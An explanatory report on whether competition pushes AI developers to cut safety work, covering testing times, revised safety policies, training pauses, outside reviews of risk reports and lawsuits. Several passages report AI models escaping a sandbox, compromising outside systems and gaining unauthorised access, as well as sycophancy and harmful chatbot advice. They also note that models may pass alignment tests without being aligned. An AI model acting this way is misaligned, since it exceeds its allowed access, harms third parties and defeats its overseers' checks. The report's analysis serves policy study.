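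An accident can hurt a developer's reputation without a court case, but it may also hurt the reputations of its rivals. Suppose that in the two-developer game, any accident costs both developers $50 million. Each would then gain $8 million from a rule that made both test fully, compared with $4 million before. But without the rule, each would still gain $6 million by cutting its testing short, because testing its own model doesn't protect it from its rival's accidents. Shared reputational damage therefore gives developers more reason to support a common rule, but no more reason to test fully without one.

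### Short leads

If rivals catch up within months, releasing first may not be worth much. Later entrants can also copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues cite evidence that the advantages of entering later often outweigh those of being first, and say that developers would have less reason to race if this were true of AI.

Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an early lead might last. A developer with more users collects more data to improve its next model, and can use its own best model to speed up its research. Customers may also stay because an assistant has learned their habits or because their software depends on it.

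Delay can be expensive even for a developer with a short lead. Suppose it would earn an extra $100 million for each month before rivals caught up. It would earn less in total from a four-month lead than from a year's lead, but two months of testing would cost it $200 million in either case. If the lead was only two months, testing would eliminate all of the extra earnings.

Close competition may also make developers more reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.2 gives 0.2. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, similarly finds that a much weaker competitor doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

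A smaller reward for being first makes full testing more attractive, regardless of who an accident would harm. But if all the harm falls on outsiders and the developer pays nothing, L in the two-developer game is zero, and even a tiny gain from releasing early makes it worthwhile to cut testing short.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the race would end. Participants who fell behind became more likely to choose unsafe development. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that choices would depend on the level of risk or on participants' general willingness to take risks. The participants had no customers to lose and no lawyers or safety staff to advise them, so a company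 in the same position might be more careful.

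## What developers have done under competitive pressure

Theoretical models can show when rivals would push a developer to cut safety work. Researchers have to look at what developers did to find out whether this has happened. Several kinds of evidence could help, but each can be explained in more than one way.

| Evidence | Possible sign of less safety work | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Testers get days instead of months | Automated tests are faster |
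| Stated policies | A developer withdraws a promise | The promise was badly designed |
| Release dates | A model comes out on time despite warnings | The developer judged the risk to be small |
| Staff and spending | A smaller share goes to safety | Product teams have taken over the work |

Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without rivals. A company that tests a model for two weeks might have tested it for two months without competitors, or it might still have stopped at two weeks because its investors wanted revenue. The most informative cases are those in which a developer changed its plans soon after a rival's move, or gave its rivals as the reason.

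### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous capabilities. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model released that month, had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. Eight people familiar with the process told the newspaper about pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of rivals. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

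OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation could explain part of the cut in testing time, since a computer can ask a model thousands of questions overnight, but it helps less with faults that nobody has thought to look for. The six months spent on GPT-4 may also be an unfair standard, because o3 was one of several similar models that OpenAI released within a year.

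The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety team had compressed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a deadline that May. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. The date suggests that OpenAI wanted to get ahead of Google, but it doesn't prove that the tests would have taken longer without that competition.

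More testing time doesn't help if a developer ignores what its testers find. Some testers sensed a problem with the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model's responses more flattering, but OpenAI released it anyway.

### Policies that take rivals into account

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company will handle severe risks from its AI systems, such as help with making biological weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

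The clause makes some sense. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict limits on ChatGPT prevent less harm than before but still inconvenience honest users. However, the risks add up when every developer reasons this way. Suppose one careless developer's model creates a 4 per cent yearly chance of a serious attack, and each further model with weak safeguards adds 0.4 percentage points. If ten more developers weakened their safeguards, the chance would double to 8 per cent, even though each could call its own addition small.

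The clause shows that OpenAI expected that competition might affect its safeguards, but not that competition has affected them. The company would have to announce any use of the clause.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic's change went further because, in February 2026, it replaced this commitment with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements by itself.

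In return, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for its safety work. These promises are easier to keep than a promise to stop, but they give outsiders more to examine.

This is the clearest documented case of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of its rivals. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace of development. It did not cite lost sales, and a developer with no interest in profit could make the same argument. The public explanation therefore supports the idea that racing undermines restraint, but gives little evidence about whether competition for users is the cause.

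Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames AI companies for the race they now cite as an excuse. He thinks it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. This criticism is less fair to Anthropic than to the industry as a whole, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

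The same Atlas Daily article describes a case in which restraint attracted customers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands over how the military could use its models. But this was a highly public dispute about the use of a model. Few people would hear about an extra month of testing, and even fewer would download an app because of it.

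### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to strong reviews. About two weeks later, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, according to The Wall Street Journal and The Information. He told them it was a critical time for ChatGPT and that they should concentrate on its speed, reliability and personalisation. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December.

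The memo is good evidence that a rival's better model can change a developer's priorities within days. However, the projects Altman postponed were commercial, including advertising and agents for health and shopping. Reports of the memo did not describe any cut to safety testing.

A race to improve a chatbot can still affect safety indirectly. The memo called for better use of user signals, the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. However, both users and safety researchers want reliability.

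### Pauses after the incidents of 2026

Developers have also slowed down while their rivals were close behind. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its models had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment) and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

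OpenAI paused training for two weeks and added security controls, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic paused some of its training to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Anthropic therefore gave up some commercial work to improve safety while OpenAI was competing for the same business customers.

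These pauses fit the theory that visible danger can restrain developers even when they compete, but the pauses came after the harm. According to Fortune (2026), an OpenAI employee who often comments on AI under the name roon welcomed them but wrote that next time the companies should act before losing control of anything.

Because both companies slowed down within weeks of each other, neither lost as much ground as it would have by pausing on its own. Some people in the industry credited the slowdowns to an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, which called for the ability to slow AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei, several other Anthropic founders and staff at OpenAI signed it. But the incidents alone would have given both companies a reason to stop and fix their test environments.

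Both companies have said they want more than voluntary restraint. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than "private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Their position fits the two-developer game, in which both gain from a common rule, but it also suits a company that doesn't want to slow down yet.

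### Anthropic's delay and release pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend) and make its weights harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic had made it "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

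Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This pause affects customers sooner than the training delay does, because a model that hasn't started training wouldn't reach them for months. Anthropic can still use unreleased models itself, but as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

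Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. Anthropic took a real commercial risk by delaying, which is the opposite of what a simple race model predicts.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, when the company had been on the stock market for only eleven days, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise doesn't show that investors valued the delay, because some may have been reacting to rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Those rumours had spread over the preceding weekend, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*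 (2026).

Anthropic was also under pressure from people who wanted more caution. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. A company that recruits partly on its reputation for safety could lose staff by ignoring such criticism.

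Amodei calls a related effect a "Race to the Top". New recruits often choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but speeds up the field. Mowshowitz doubts that the added influence justifies the added speed, because rivals copy Anthropic's pace as well as its safety practices. Mowshowitz also considers even the best current practices inadequate, and worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will get them hired.

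Some outsiders asked whether the pause was real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be a serious deception and that an employee would probably expose it. Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing its earlier training schedule.

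### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of difference

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that the calculation assumes other research at Anthropic continues. Staff can still improve existing models through post-training, test new methods on small models and write better software, so the company makes about 94 per cent of its normal progress during the delay and loses about two and a half days. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

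The figure measures how much later AI would reach certain levels of capability, such as doing AI research without people. It doesn't include the business Anthropic might lose, which could be considerable if a rival's model came out first, or the value of safety work done during the delay. If Anthropic used those weeks to prevent the theft of its weights, the delay could be worthwhile even if it didn't slow capabilities at all.

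The estimate also depends on a forecast of unusually fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If progress depends more on large new pretraining runs than the group assumes, delaying a run would matter more.

By the same group's estimates, the wait before using new models in research would have a larger effect:

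| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up for every model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A wait before each model slows the loop in which better models help build even better ones, so its effect accumulates. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) similarly calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that research would continue during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their calculation uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it doesn't independently confirm that group's figures.

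Anthropic can also delay more easily because it is developing AI faster. According to ABC News, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could stop all research for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did the year before.

### Whether outsiders can check safety work

Customers who want to reward careful developers need to know which developers are careful. Anthropic's risk reports are an attempt to provide this information, and METR has reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions.

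METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. This gives buyers of future models limited reassurance, since each new model is likely to be more capable.

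The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples missing from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only the public report would therefore have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

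METR had much better access for its second review, which covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic shared the private report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether they affected the findings.

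A threshold is also hard to enforce when the company that must obey it can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Developers may have good reasons for such updates, because they keep learning about the risks. But a reviewer then has to check the threshold as well as the model.

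Part of the difficulty is scientific. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. No settled method can measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to pass it. Knowing how many weeks a company spent on testing therefore doesn't tell an inspector whether the tests would find the danger.

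Amodei wants the law to require evaluators inside each company, with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could check whether a delay happened, or whether managers shortened a test to meet a launch date. METR's two reviews assess how dangerous Anthropic's models are, but not whether Anthropic would have made them safer without competitors.

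### Staff and spending

Figures on safety staff and budgets could show whether developers devote less to safety as competition grows, but developers release them only occasionally and in forms that are hard to compare. In 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* found no studies that directly examined this question, and neither the announcements since then nor the newspaper reports on testing time answer it.

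In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after the team's two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups, so the team's closure doesn't show how much safety work the company stopped doing.

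Anthropic, by contrast, has recently moved dozens of technical staff from building and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, Nolan reports. Amodei described the first group's move as indefinite, so this is more than a brief response to an incident. But without the total number of staff in each area, outsiders can't tell whether safety's share of the work grew. Some of these employees will protect model weights from theft, which also protects Anthropic's business.

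A useful comparison would report, for every major developer, the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, the number of people testing it, and the share of computing power spent on safety research. Researchers could then see whether these figures fell when a rival launched a better model. They would still need to allow for automation, which can make a smaller team more effective.

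### Whether harm costs developers enough, soon enough

Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm after a release. In the two-developer game, the threat of having to pay was a sufficient deterrent only if an accident would cost the developer more than 12.5 times its gain from moving first.

Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms as well. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

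The courts have yet to decide these claims, so nobody knows what they will cost. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion, or roughly $1 billion a week. A $1 billion judgment would hurt a company that loses money, but it might cost less than falling behind for a few months. Court orders to change the product, or a loss of trust among parents, could matter more than damages.

Lawsuits are also slow compared with model releases. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, eight months before the eight states sued. But a developer can respond to the threat of a suit long before a verdict. Kahn notes that OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, two months after Florida's suit. The company had other reasons, including pressure from parents, so the timing suggests but doesn't prove that the suit influenced the decision.

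Families had accused Character.AI of contributing to mental health problems and suicides among teenagers. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts more of the blame on development costs. The company might have failed even if nobody had sued, so other developers can't attribute the bankruptcy simply to unsafe products.

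The lawsuits seem to have changed how Character.AI treated children. The first prominent suit over a teenager's death came in October 2024, and about a year later the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. By then, the service had been available for about three years.

Bankruptcy also limits what victims can recover. Character.AI owed more than $50 million, and in early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Unless the company has substantial other assets, the sale won't cover its existing debts, let alone large damages to families. Its founders and early investors may already have earned more from the company than they will lose.

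State attorneys general tried to keep the safety problems from passing to a new owner. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice in which they told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and the privacy of users' chats. They also said in the notice that the service had more than 20 million monthly users. Character.AI says it will keep running under the buyer and that the accounts and data of under-18s will not transfer.
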